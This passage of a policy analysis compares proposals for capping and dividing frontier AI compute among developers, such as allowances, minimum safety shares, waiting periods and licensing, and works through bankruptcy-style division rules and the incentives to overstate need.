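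Bornstein and Bedi deliberately base these allowances largely on past size. They think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a newer, smaller company such as Harvey AI, because OpenAI would have to turn users away. They also want the allowances to be free because they fear companies would move abroad if they had to pay.

Under the formula, the sum of the allowances grows as companies do more inference, so the regulator would have to lower the company factors to hold the five developers to 400 units. If all five exactly met the benchmark, a factor of 0.4 for everyone would let them do 200, 100, 60, 32 and 8 units of inference. The proportional rule, which gives every claimant the same percentage of its claim, would give them the same amounts.

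Bornstein and Bedi also model how a company would respond. The company chooses an amount of compute, x, and pays a fixed amount, a, for each FLOP. Its model's error is 1/xᵏ, where k measures how quickly more compute reduces the error, so each extra FLOP helps less than the one before. Without a cap, the company does best by using (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) FLOP. If allowances trade at a price b per FLOP, the best amount falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), because using an allowance means giving up the chance to sell it. With k = 1 and a and b both at 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 FLOP to about 7.

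The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the second formula, so in this model the initial division affects how rich each company is but not how much compute it uses. A company with a large allotment uses as much compute as an otherwise identical company with a small one, but sells more allowances or buys fewer. This result would matter for any tradable permit if it held in practice, but it may not hold for a start-up that can't borrow, because a free allotment could determine whether the start-up can afford to operate at all.

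The model also takes the price of allowances as given. If the regulator issued more allowances than companies needed, the price would fall towards zero and companies would have no reason to cut back. Because the model covers only one year, it also leaves out a company's incentive to do more inference now to get a larger allowance later.

Small companies would gain from trading only if they were more efficient than large ones. Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips and developed cheaper methods of training and inference. But they also report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. So Google could well sell allowances. Basing allowances on a two-year average would also put fast-growing companies at a disadvantage. A developer that did 20 units of inference two years ago and 80 last year would receive an allowance for 50.

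A developer that ran short of allowances could also move chips from serving users to training new models. That might suit Bornstein and Bedi, who want to protect research, but it would work against any attempt to slow frontier development.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, would instead require companies to do more inference. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. The group calls its proposals tentative and would start the safety minimum at about 5%. Auditors with extensive access inside each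 company would check the shares.

The 5% is a percentage of whatever the developer already has, so the gaps between developers stay the same. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 show what this would mean:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 5% for capabilities research | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP using all of that 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | about 87,000 | about 5 weeks |
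| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | about 31,000 | about 3 months |
| Start-up with 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 50 | about 170 years |

The times are again based on the assumption that 100,000 H100s would take about a month. The start-up is in the table only for comparison, since the AI Futures Project would apply its minimums to frontier companies. It argues that a compute-based slowdown would treat those companies equally and would be hard for a government to use against one it disliked. The percentages would be equal, but OpenAI would still have 2.8 times as much research compute as SpaceXAI.

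The minimums also do not limit total compute. If every developer doubled its fleet, capabilities research could double too. To gain one chip for capabilities research, a developer would have to obtain 20 and find outside customers for 14 of them. This favours companies with money and a popular product. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to train on customer data, which would otherwise give developers with many customers another advantage.

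Some companies would also have to change more than others to comply. OpenAI would have to raise the share of its compute used for inference from about half in 2025 to 70%. Serving customers accounted for at most about a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic would have to at least double that share, though it has the customer demand to do so.

Under a 70% minimum for outside customers, a laboratory with few customers might have to leave chips idle. The AI Futures Project mentions idle chips only for a 100% minimum, which it proposes as a simple way to enforce a temporary pause. Suppose C has 60 units of compute but only enough customers to use 21. Since 21 is 70% of 30, C can run only 30 units in total: 21 for customers, 7.5 for safety and 1.5 for capabilities. The other 30 would sit idle. If the rule applied to all the chips C owned, and not just those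 in use, C would have to get rid of some to comply.

C could cut its prices to attract more customers. It could also rent chips to other developers, as SpaceX does, if the regulator counted that as serving outside customers. A non-profit research institute with a frontier model but no commercial service would find the rule hardest to meet.

The safety minimum would also help small developers, because anyone could read the results of the research. For OpenAI, the minimum would be a quarter of its estimated fleet, or about 436,000 H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project assumes that this safety work would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute would. Some of that benefit would go to developers that could not have run the experiments themselves. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040,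 goes further and makes all AI research public.

Foreign developers would be the most obvious beneficiaries of a domestic limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped advancing, Chinese ones would take about a year to catch up. It still favours pacing domestic development, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy.

The Institute for Progress also wants to move compute and staff away from the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research, towards serving users or making AI safer. It says pacing should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, but it does not propose percentages or say what each developer should keep.

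### The same limit for every developer

A cap can also be the same fixed number for every developer. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, drafted an international agreement that sets the same ceiling for every training run. If the ceiling in our example were 100 units and each developer made one run, A, B and C would each use 100 units, D would use 80 and E would use 20. The total happens to be 400, and the equal-awards rule would divide it the same way. D and E would lose nothing, while A would lose 400 of the 500 units it wanted.

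But a ceiling per run doesn't limit the number of runs, so the developers' total training compute stays unequal even though their largest runs are equal. A could use its 500 units to train five models of 100 units each and release the best one. It could also test many more ideas on a small scale before starting a large run.

Another limit of this kind is a waiting period. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei proposed that the law start with a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Work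 on safety would be exempt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) called the 14-day offer wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities once AI begins to improve itself. Six of the 14-day waits in Anthropic's experiment would total 84 days, whereas six of the 60- to 90-day waits in the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months.

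During a wait, developers keep all their chips and can use them to serve customers, study safety or continue capabilities research with older models. The largest developers would lose the most, because they would otherwise have run the most research with the new model.

The wait could also help the developer in second place. Suppose A finishes a record-breaking model on 1 January and has to wait 90 days, until 1 April. B finishes an equally good model on 1 March. If the law covered only models that advance the frontier, B could start using its model at once, a month before A. Parekh reports that Amodei said the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so such cases could be common. Legislators could avoid the problem by applying the wait to every new model above a stated level of capability.

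The AI Futures Project has a stricter version, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This might help the leader instead, because A's nine-month-old model could be better than anything D has trained. A could use that model in its research, while D could not use its own newest model. D would do better if it could buy access to A's older model.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argues for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged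 that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult.

OpenAI gives no number for the first limit and names no body to enforce it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Any ceiling on capability would not divide compute among developers, but it would change how useful compute was to them. Once A reached the ceiling, more training compute would not let it release a better model, and smaller developers could catch up. A could still serve more users and prepare for the limit to rise. A developer with efficient methods would gain because it could reach the same ceiling with fewer chips.

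Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute, according to UA.News, and wants a regulator to set them. The two companies agree on much, though Amodei wants an act of Congress and OpenAI doesn't say what the government's role should be.

The AI Futures Project would ultimately like to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require every company to stay below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Developers with weaker models would probably meet this limit easily. But the combined risk would grow with the number of developers. If a government would accept a total of 3% a month, three companies could each have about 1%, but six could each have only about 0.5%, so existing companies would have a reason to oppose new entrants.

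### Licences and approvals

By June 2026, the United States had an informal licensing system for frontier models, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). On 12 June, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from the market. At first it was unclear whether the administration had singled out Anthropic, but by the end of the month OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval. Lee took this as evidence of a wider policy.

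The number of approvals is not fixed, so these licences are not scarce, and the main burden is delay. A month's delay to a release loses OpenAI more revenue than it loses a start-up, but it might put a start-up with one product and little cash out of business. Both known cases involved very large developers, so they are weak evidence of how the government would treat a small one.

Anthropic wants Congress to put such a system into law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, which would go beyond the president's executive order on AI. The Institute for Security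 and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposal to US aircraft certification, and notes that OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, under which an evaluator could not block a release.

By November, Amodei was proposing that testers should be able to block a company's internal training as well as its releases, according to Parekh. This would directly affect how developers use compute. If a regulator stopped A's training run, A would keep its chips and could use them for something else. Nothing in the accounts of the proposal suggests that other developers would receive them.

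The bills that Amodei supports in Congress, which the blog thezvi lists as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, deal mainly with chips and China. They concern which countries can get chips and chip-making equipment, and would not divide compute among American developers. A separate draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress leaked in October 2026. According to UA.News, the dispute that followed was partly about whether federal rules would override state laws.

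Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ties licensing more closely to the supply of compute. He argues that because the newest chips are scarce, governments could make access to large numbers of them conditional on accepting oversight. A developer would notify the government before a frontier training run and submit a risk assessment. In time, it might also need approval to start the run and to release the model. A developer that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for such a run.

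This decides who may buy chips, but not how many each buyer gets. Suppose B refuses oversight and the other four developers accept. B's claim of 250 units drops out, but the remaining claims still total 750 units, and only 400 are available. The chip makers would presumably keep choosing among the approved buyers as they do now, unless the government added a division rule.

Belfield expects the rules to affect only five to ten companies, since training runs below a rising compute threshold would be exempt. He also expects compliance to cost a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. That seems plausible for A, but in 2024 no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels. As with the Diffusion Rule's security conditions, the cost would burden the smallest covered developers most.

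Belfield would extend the same condition to countries. Under an international agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Even a careful developer would get none of these chips if its country were uncertified. He also considers a joint project of the United States and its allies that would take over frontier training. A to E would then no longer have separate shares of compute for the largest runs, and their influence would depend on their role in the project.

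### The proposals compared

Where the designers did not specify a division rule, the table gives the one that follows most naturally from the design.

| Proposal | Implied division rule | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted permits (Christoph) | Initial division open, with auctions mentioned; trading afterwards | Developers with strong safeguards, especially large ones that can spread the cost |
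| Inference allowances (Bornstein and Bedi) | Roughly proportional to past inference, adjusted for efficiency | Established developers; efficient ones of any size can sell allowances |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety (AI Futures Project) | Same percentage of each developer's existing compute | Large developers with many customers; small ones can use the published research |
| Nine-month age limit on models used for research (AI Futures Project) | Same age limit for everyone | Developers with strong older models |
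| Ceiling per training run (MIRI researchers) | Equal awards, if each developer makes only one run | Developers whose planned runs are below the ceiling |
| Waiting period before a new model can help build the next (Amodei) | Same number of days for each frontier developer | Developers just behind the leader |
| Capability limits (OpenAI) | Same capability ceiling for everyone; compute undivided | Developers that are catching up or need less compute |
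| Informal US approval of releases | Case by case, with no fixed number of approvals | Developers that can afford to wait |
| Government power to block dangerous models (Anthropic) | Permission for every model that passes the tests | Developers that can pay for testing and safeguards |
| Chip access conditional on oversight (Belfield) | Access for all who comply; division among them open | Large developers that accept oversight |

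## What do the standard division rules give to large and small developers?

Most proposals for capping compute don't specify how to split the total, but economists have studied the general problem for decades. They call it a claims problem when several parties' claims on a resource add up to more than there is. The standard example is a bankrupt company that owes more than it owns. O'Neill's *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982) introduced the formal model, and Thomson's *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014) surveyed the large literature that followed.

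A division rule sets each claimant's award based on the supply and the list of claims. No award can be negative or exceed the claim, and the awards must add up to the whole supply. The AI Diffusion Rule's country caps would have failed the last requirement because they could leave chips unallocated.

*Historical claims problems* (2025) lists four rules as the most prominent. Applied to the 400 units in our example, they give these results:

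| Developer | Claim | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 | 100 | 325 | 150 |
| B | 250 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 125 |
| C | 150 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| D | 80 | 32 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| E | 20 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

We still assume that all the claims are truthful, although some of these rules would reward developers for exaggerating.

### Proportional: the same percentage

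The supply is 400 and the claims total 1,000, so under the proportional rule every developer receives 40% of its claim. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026), this is the rule most used in practice. It counts every unit claimed the same, whoever claims it. The awards are the same whether the allocator divides the 400 units or the shortage of 600, because a developer that receives 40% of its claim loses 60% of it.

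The main objection is that the rule cuts E's claim by 60% even though that claim is tiny. Meeting it in full would take another 12 units, equal to 6% of A's award. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) also notes that the proportional rule may disadvantage small claimants when claims are very unequal.

A also claims more than the entire supply. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, observe that the part of a debt that exceeds the whole estate might be considered irrelevant, since nobody can receive more than there is. If the allocator counted only 400 of the 500 units A claims, A's award would fall from 200 to about 178, and the other four would share the difference.

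### Equal awards: the same amount

Under the equal-awards rule, everyone receives the same amount unless that would exceed its claim. The allocator can find this amount in three steps:

1. Dividing 400 by five gives 80 each. E wants only 20, so it receives 20 and drops out.
2. The remaining 380 units would give the other four 95 each. D wants only 80, so it receives 80 and drops out.
3. The remaining 300 units give A, B and C 100 each.

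Equal awards treats developers as having equal standing, however much they want. It meets a fairness condition that Thomson describes, under which a developer should receive its full claim if the supply could cover everyone's claims once all larger claims were reduced to match its own. For D, which claims 80 units, the reduced claims total 340, which the supply could cover, so D should receive all 80. For C, they total 550, which is more than the supply, so C has no such guarantee. Equal awards is also the most even of the rules that satisfy the three basic conditions. Its two smallest awards add up to at least as much as under any other such rule, and the same is true of its three smallest and four smallest.

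The case against it is that it ignores differences in need above the common amount. A and C both receive 100 units, which is two-thirds of C's need but only a fifth of A's. Bornstein and Bedi rejected equal inference allowances for the same reason.

### Equal losses: the same shortfall

The equal-losses rule divides the shortage of 600 units in the way that equal awards divides the supply:

1. Dividing 600 by five gives a loss of 120 each. E and D can lose only 20 and 80, so both receive nothing.
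2. The remaining 500 units of loss would be about 167 each for A, B and C. C can lose only 150, so it also receives nothing.
3. A and B share the remaining 350 units of loss. Each loses 175, which leaves A with 325 and B with 75.

The principle is that everyone should bear the same part of a common burden. Aumann and Maschler point out that some division problems are naturally seen in terms of gains and others in terms of losses. An allocator dividing new chips would be handing out gains. If a new cap forced developers to give up compute they already used, they would probably see it as a loss, and A could argue that it should not give up more units than B.

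But A's loss of 175 units is 35% of its claim, while C's loss of 150 is its entire claim. The rule is less harsh when the shortage is small. With a supply of 950, each developer would lose 10 units and E would still have half its claim. E receives nothing once the supply falls to 900, D at 660 and C at 450. The result also depends heavily on A's oversized claim. If the allocator counted only 400 units of it, A would receive about 267, B 117 and C 17.

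### The Talmud rule: half the claim as a dividing line

The fourth rule comes from a puzzle in the Talmud, an ancient text of Jewish law. Three creditors of an estate are owed 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is worth 100, they share it equally. If it is worth 300, they receive 50, 100 and 150, which is proportional. If it is worth 200, they receive 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. Commentators disagreed about these numbers for centuries, and one modern scholar suggested that a copyist had made mistakes.

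Aumann and Maschler found a single rule that explains all three cases. They started from another passage, in which two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment to the first, so only the other half is in dispute. The claimants split that half equally, which gives the first three-quarters of the garment and the second one-quarter. Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem has exactly one division in which each pair of claimants shares its combined award in this way.

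The allocator doesn't have to check every pair. If the supply is less than half the total claims, it applies the equal-awards rule to half of each claim. If the supply is more than half, it gives each developer half its claim and divides the rest by the equal-losses rule. Our supply of 400 is less than 500, which is half the total claims, so the awards to A, B, C, D and E can't exceed 250, 125, 75, 40 and 10. The allocator hands out units equally, and each developer stops receiving them when it reaches its limit. E stops at 10, when the allocator has given out a total of 50 units. D stops at 40 (total 170), C at 75 (275) and B at 125 (375). The last 25 units go to A, which ends with 150.

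A and B can check the result against the garment principle. They receive 275 units between them. B claims only 250, so it concedes 25 to A. A claims more than 275, so it concedes nothing. They split the disputed 250 equally, so B gets 125 and A gets 125 plus the conceded 25, for a total of 150.

In their fairness argument, Aumann and Maschler suggest that people who receive less than half of what they are owed write off the debt and care about what they get, while those who receive more than half care about what they have lost. They consider it unjust for one creditor to recover most of its claim while another loses most of its own. In our example, B, C, D and E each receive exactly half of their claims and A receives 30%.

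The rule has awkward consequences when supply changes. As supply grows from 375 to 625 units, every additional unit goes to A. The totals also depend on when the chips arrive. Suppose 375 units arrive first and 25 arrive later, and the allocator applies the rule to each batch, using the claims still unmet. Each developer would get 5 units from the second batch, bringing the totals to 130, 130, 80, 45 and 15. A would get 20 fewer units than if all the chips had arrived together. The other three rules give the same totals either way, which is a practical advantage when data centres open in stages.

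People's sense of fairness seems to depend on the setting. In the experiments that Thomson reviews, the proportional rule generally has the most support, but Gächter and Riedl found relatively more support for equal awards as claims became more unequal. Bosmans and Schokkaert found that people preferred a more proportional division of a bankrupt firm's assets among investors, and a more equal division of an underfunded pension among retirees. Developers that paid for their compute could compare themselves to the investors, and universities seeking access to a public supply could compare themselves to the retirees.

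### If capability rises with the logarithm of compute

So far we have compared units, but the same number of units may matter more to one developer than to another. Suppose a model's capability is k × log(x), where x is its training compute and k is a constant, so that every doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability.

The proportional rule then reduces every developer's capability by the same amount, although the larger developers lose more compute. A falls from 500 units to 200 and E from 20 to 8. Each has its full claim divided by 2.5, so each loses k × log(2.5) of capability. A still has 25 times as much compute as E, so the capability gap between them stays the same. Young (1986), in *Progressive Taxation and the Equal Sacrifice Principle*, proved the corresponding result for taxes: taking the same percentage of every income reduces everyone's utility by the same amount if,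 and only if, utility is logarithmic.

Equal awards narrows that ratio from 25:1 to 5:1, which halves the gap in capability because 25 is 5 × 5. A gets a fifth of the compute it wanted, while D and E get all of theirs. The Talmud rule narrows the ratio only to 15:1. Equal losses widens the ratio between A and B from 2:1 to more than 4:1 and gives the other three developers no compute.

With logarithmic returns, an extra unit also adds more capability for a developer that has less. After a proportional division, moving one unit from A to E would add roughly 25 times as much to E's capability as it took from A's. An allocator maximizing the five developers' total capability would keep transferring units this way until it reached the equal-awards division. An allocator that cared only about the best model would move units in the opposite direction.

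### How well the assumption holds

The evidence supports a logarithmic relationship on average. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. They found that ten times as much training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

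On that estimate, a 60% cut in compute lowers the log-odds by about 0.31 for every developer. The loss in percentage points depends on what the model would have scored without the cut. A score of 50% would fall to about 42%, and a score of 90% to about 87%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also found that attainable scores follow an S-shaped curve, which flattens towards the top. A cut to A's compute might therefore barely lower its score on an easy test, even if it greatly lowered its score on a hard one.

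Researchers also measure a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) explains that loss falls as a power of compute, and that this relationship is very precise for overall loss but doesn't show how different capabilities affect one another. Under a power law, cutting every developer's compute by the same proportion raises each one's loss by the same percentage rather than the same amount. This is a kind of equal treatment, but it is little guide to which developer's model will be more useful or more dangerous.

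Developers also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. Even within a single company, models near the top of the range were about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. If a developer's efficiency advantage stays constant, a 60% cut still reduces its capability by the same amount as anyone else's. But we can no longer tell who is ahead from the ratio of compute. Suppose E were ten times as efficient as A. Under equal awards, E's 20 units would equal 200 of A's, and E would overtake A, which has only 100. Under the proportional rule, E's 8 units would equal 80 of A's, and A would stay ahead with 200.

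Efficiency matters less for the best models, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Their measure counts the compute used to train each model but not the compute used in the many earlier experiments, so it may understate how much a large developer gains from spare units.

### If a useful run has a minimum size

The logarithmic formula assumes that a developer can do something worthwhile with any allotment, but a frontier run may need some minimum amount of compute. If the minimum is 100 units, equal awards leaves three developers able to do a useful run, the proportional and Talmud rules leave two, and equal losses leaves one. The comparison changes quickly as the minimum rises:

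| Minimum useful run (units) | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Equal awards supports the most developers when the minimum is 100, but none when it is 110. An allocator that wants competition at the frontier therefore needs a good estimate of the minimum before choosing equal awards, and that estimate will go out of date. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the training compute of the top-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold in less than three years. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among major developers. An allotment too small for the frontier may therefore still be enough to train a useful but less capable model.

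### Licences that cannot be split

An allocator can guarantee that every award is large enough by issuing fewer but larger licences. Suppose it issues four, each allowing one run of 100 units in a given month. The proportional rule would entitle A to 2 licences, B to 1, C to 0.6, D to 0.32 and E to 0.08. A and B can receive their full shares, but C, D and E have to settle which of them gets the fourth licence.

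The allocator could round the numbers and give the licence to C, which has the largest fraction. Rounding can have strange effects when the number of claimants changes. Aumann and Maschler give the example of Oklahoma, which became a US state in 1907. The House of Representatives added five seats for it, but under a rounding method used until 1901, New York would have lost a seat to Maine, although nothing about either state had changed. A developer could similarly lose a licence when a newcomer enters, even if the allocator adds enough licences for the newcomer.

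A lottery could give C a 60% chance of the fourth licence, D 32% and E 8%. Each would receive its proportional share on average, but a small developer could wait a long time to win. With monthly draws, E would have a 12% chance of winning nothing in 25 months. Lotteries also help when two developers have equal claims to a single licence, because the allocator can give them equal chances even though only one can win.

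A different kind of lottery, which Thomson traces to O'Neill, puts developers in a random order and meets each claim in full until the supply runs out. On average, A would receive 175 units, B about 117, C 67, D 33 and E 8, which is close to the proportional awards. In any single draw, however, D and E would each have a 5-in-12 chance of receiving their whole claim and would otherwise receive nothing. The all-or-nothing result suits a developer whose project is worthless at half size, and the random order removes the advantage that large developers have from ordering first when suppliers fill orders as they arrive.

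Taking turns gives the same long-run shares as the monthly draw, but without the luck. Over 25 months, C could have the fourth licence 15 times, D 8 times and E twice. D and E would have to save up work for their turns, since each turn would give them more than they asked for in a month, and keep their staff together in between. E's second model might come out a year after its first. If the minimum useful run had grown by then, the turn could be worth much less than the developer expected.

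C, D and E could instead pool their shares (60, 32 and 8 units, 100 in total) and train one model. They would get a useful run every month, but they would have to agree on the model's design, its safeguards and who could sell it. The three might also become a single competitor. Under some division rules, applying as a single claimant also changes the total a group receives.

Finally, the allocator could rank the applicants. One method that Thomson describes gives one licence to the highest-ranked applicant, reduces that applicant's remaining claim by one, and ranks everyone again. If the applicant with the largest remaining claim always ranks first, A receives the first three licences and B the fourth, which is close to the equal-losses result. Ranking by safety record or research quality could give a very different result.

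Larger licences also mean that fewer can be issued. The same 400 units could support four runs of 100, two of 200 or one of 400, so an allocator has to choose between more developers and larger runs.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Equal losses is the best of the four rules for an allocator that wants the most capable single model, because it gives A the most compute, though giving A all 400 units would be even better. For the highest total capability across developers, logarithmic returns favour equal awards, provided small runs are useful and the developers are about equally efficient.

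If the goal is competition, the allocator should first estimate the minimum useful run. Equal awards does best if the minimum is 100 units or less. At 110, the Talmud rule does better because it gives both A and B enough. If the minimum is more than 125 but no more than 200, none of the four rules gives more than one developer enough, but two licences of 200 units each would support two developers. Above 200, the supply covers only one useful run at a time.

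An allocator that needs the leader's consent would probably find the proportional rule easiest to defend, because it preserves every ratio between developers and, with logarithmic returns, every gap in capability. The equal awards rule would erase the differences between A, B and C. An allocator that mainly wants to protect small developers could choose equal awards, which gives D and E everything they ask for, or the Talmud rule, which gives them half of what they ask for and leaves more for A and B.

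Safety is harder to match to a rule because none of the four depends on a developer's safeguards. The equal-losses rule would leave only two developers to supervise, but it would concentrate power in A. The allocator could instead exclude unsafe applicants before dividing the compute, but this would change what the others receive. If B failed a safety review, a proportional division of the 400 units would give two-thirds of B's compute to A, the largest developer, raising A's award from 200 to about 267.

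## When does a developer gain by overstating its need?

All of these awards depend on what the developers claim, and so far each of the five has claimed only what it needs. Suppose D asks for 160 units instead of 80 under the proportional rule. Total claims rise from 1,000 to 1,080, so the allocator can fill about 37% of each claim instead of 40%. D's award rises from 32 units to about 59, and A's falls from 200 to about 185. B, C and E also lose a little.

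D still has less than the 80 units it needs, so it has reason to overstate its need further. If the others stay honest, D can get all 80 by claiming 230. C, which needs almost twice as much as D, would then receive only 52.

Small developers gain the most from exaggerating, relative to their size. If E doubles its claim, its award rises by 96%, while A's award rises by only 33% if A does the same. E's exaggeration takes only 4 of A's 200 units, so A has little reason to challenge it. When A doubles its claim, the other four developers lose 67 units between them, and D's award falls to 21.

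If all five double their claims, the awards return to where they started and nobody gains. The allocator now sees claims for 2,000 units and may conclude that supply covers a fifth of demand, when it covers two-fifths. No developer can safely return to honesty alone, since D would get only 17 units if it were the only one to claim its true need. In practice, developers would exaggerate by different multiples, so the allocator could learn little about their relative needs even from the ratios between claims.

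### Exaggeration under the other rules

The table shows what D receives if it raises its claim while the others stay honest. D can use only 80 units.

| D's claim | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (its true need) | 32 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| 160 | 59 | 95 | 0 | 80 |
| 230 | 80 | 95 | 37 | 105 |

Equal losses is the easiest rule for the largest developer to exploit. A gets 325 units if it claims its true need of 500. Each extra unit it claims takes another half unit from B, until A receives the entire supply by claiming 650. D gains nothing by doubling its claim, because it has to claim more than 175 units to receive any.

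When supply is this short, the Talmud rule limits each award to half the claim, so D gets exactly what it needs by doubling its claim. If every developer doubles its claim, half of each claim equals the true need, and the awards become 100, 100, 100, 80 and 20, the same as under the equal-awards rule.

The proportional rule can lead to the same result. Suppose the allocator refuses any claim above 400 units, the whole supply. A, B and C would each claim 400 and still be short. D would claim 320 and E 80, just enough to receive 80 and 20 units. A, B and C would receive 100 each, and no developer could gain by changing its claim. An allocator that chose the proportional rule to respect differences in need would instead make equal awards, and could no longer tell A's need from C's.

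### Why equal awards resists exaggeration

Under the equal-awards rule, A, B and C each receive 100 units, and claiming more changes nothing. If C claims 1,000 units, it still gets 100. If C claims 90, it gets 90, and A and B share the 10 units it gave up.

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, explained what is special about this rule. He assumed that each claimant has an ideal amount and is worse off the further its award is from that amount, in either direction. His "uniform rule" is the same as equal awards when there is too little to go round. He proved that it is the only rule that meets three conditions:

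- It is efficient, which in a shortage means that nobody receives more than its ideal amount.
- It is anonymous, so awards depend on what claimants want and not on who they are.
- It is strategy-proof, so no claimant can gain by misreporting what it wants, whatever the others report.

The proof shows that under any such rule, the other claimants' reports set a lower and an upper limit for each claimant. A claimant that asks for an amount between its limits gets that amount, and otherwise it gets the nearest limit. In our example, the lower limits are all zero, and the upper limits are 100 for A, B and C, 95 for D and 80 for E. A developer's own claim can't change its limits, so it does best by asking for what it wants. Anonymity requires the same formula to set everyone's limits, and since the awards must add up to the supply, only one formula is possible.

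The result depends on D not wanting more than 80 units. As the table shows, D would receive 95 if it claimed 160. It would gain nothing by lying if it had to leave the extra 15 units idle, but if it could rent them to A at a profit, it would gain, and A, B and C would each lose 5 units. Developers rent capacity to one another, as in SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google, so an allocator that uses equal awards also needs a rule about resale.

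A queue in a fixed order is also strategy-proof, because each developer takes what it wants from what is left. Sprumont mentions this scheme, which fails the anonymity condition. If suppliers let developers compete for places in the queue, developers have a reason to order early, possibly before they know what they need.

Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, modelled a supplier with limited capacity and several retailers, each of which knows its own ideal stock. They found that no allocation rule can both lead retailers to order honestly and maximize their total profit. To send more units where they earn most, the supplier has to respond to reports of high need, and retailers can then profit by overstating their need.

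An allocator can reduce this drawback by giving developers different weights. If A had a weight of 3, B of 2 and the others of 1, the equal-awards method would give them about 163, 109, 54, 54 and 20 units. Developers would still gain nothing by exaggerating their claims, provided the weights didn't depend on those claims. But if the allocator based the weights on size, developers would have a reason to misstate their size instead.

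### The rationing game

Economists who study supply chains call overstating need in a shortage the "rationing game". Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang analysed it in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) as one of four reasons why orders vary more than sales.

In Lee and colleagues' model, several identical retailers order from one manufacturer before anyone knows how much it can produce. If output falls short of total orders, the manufacturer divides it in proportion to the orders. A retailer loses p for each unit it is short and h for each unit left over. With unlimited supply, it would order enough to meet demand with probability p/(p + h), which is 75% if a unit short costs three times as much as a unit left over. Lee and colleagues proved that every retailer orders more than this when supply may fall short.

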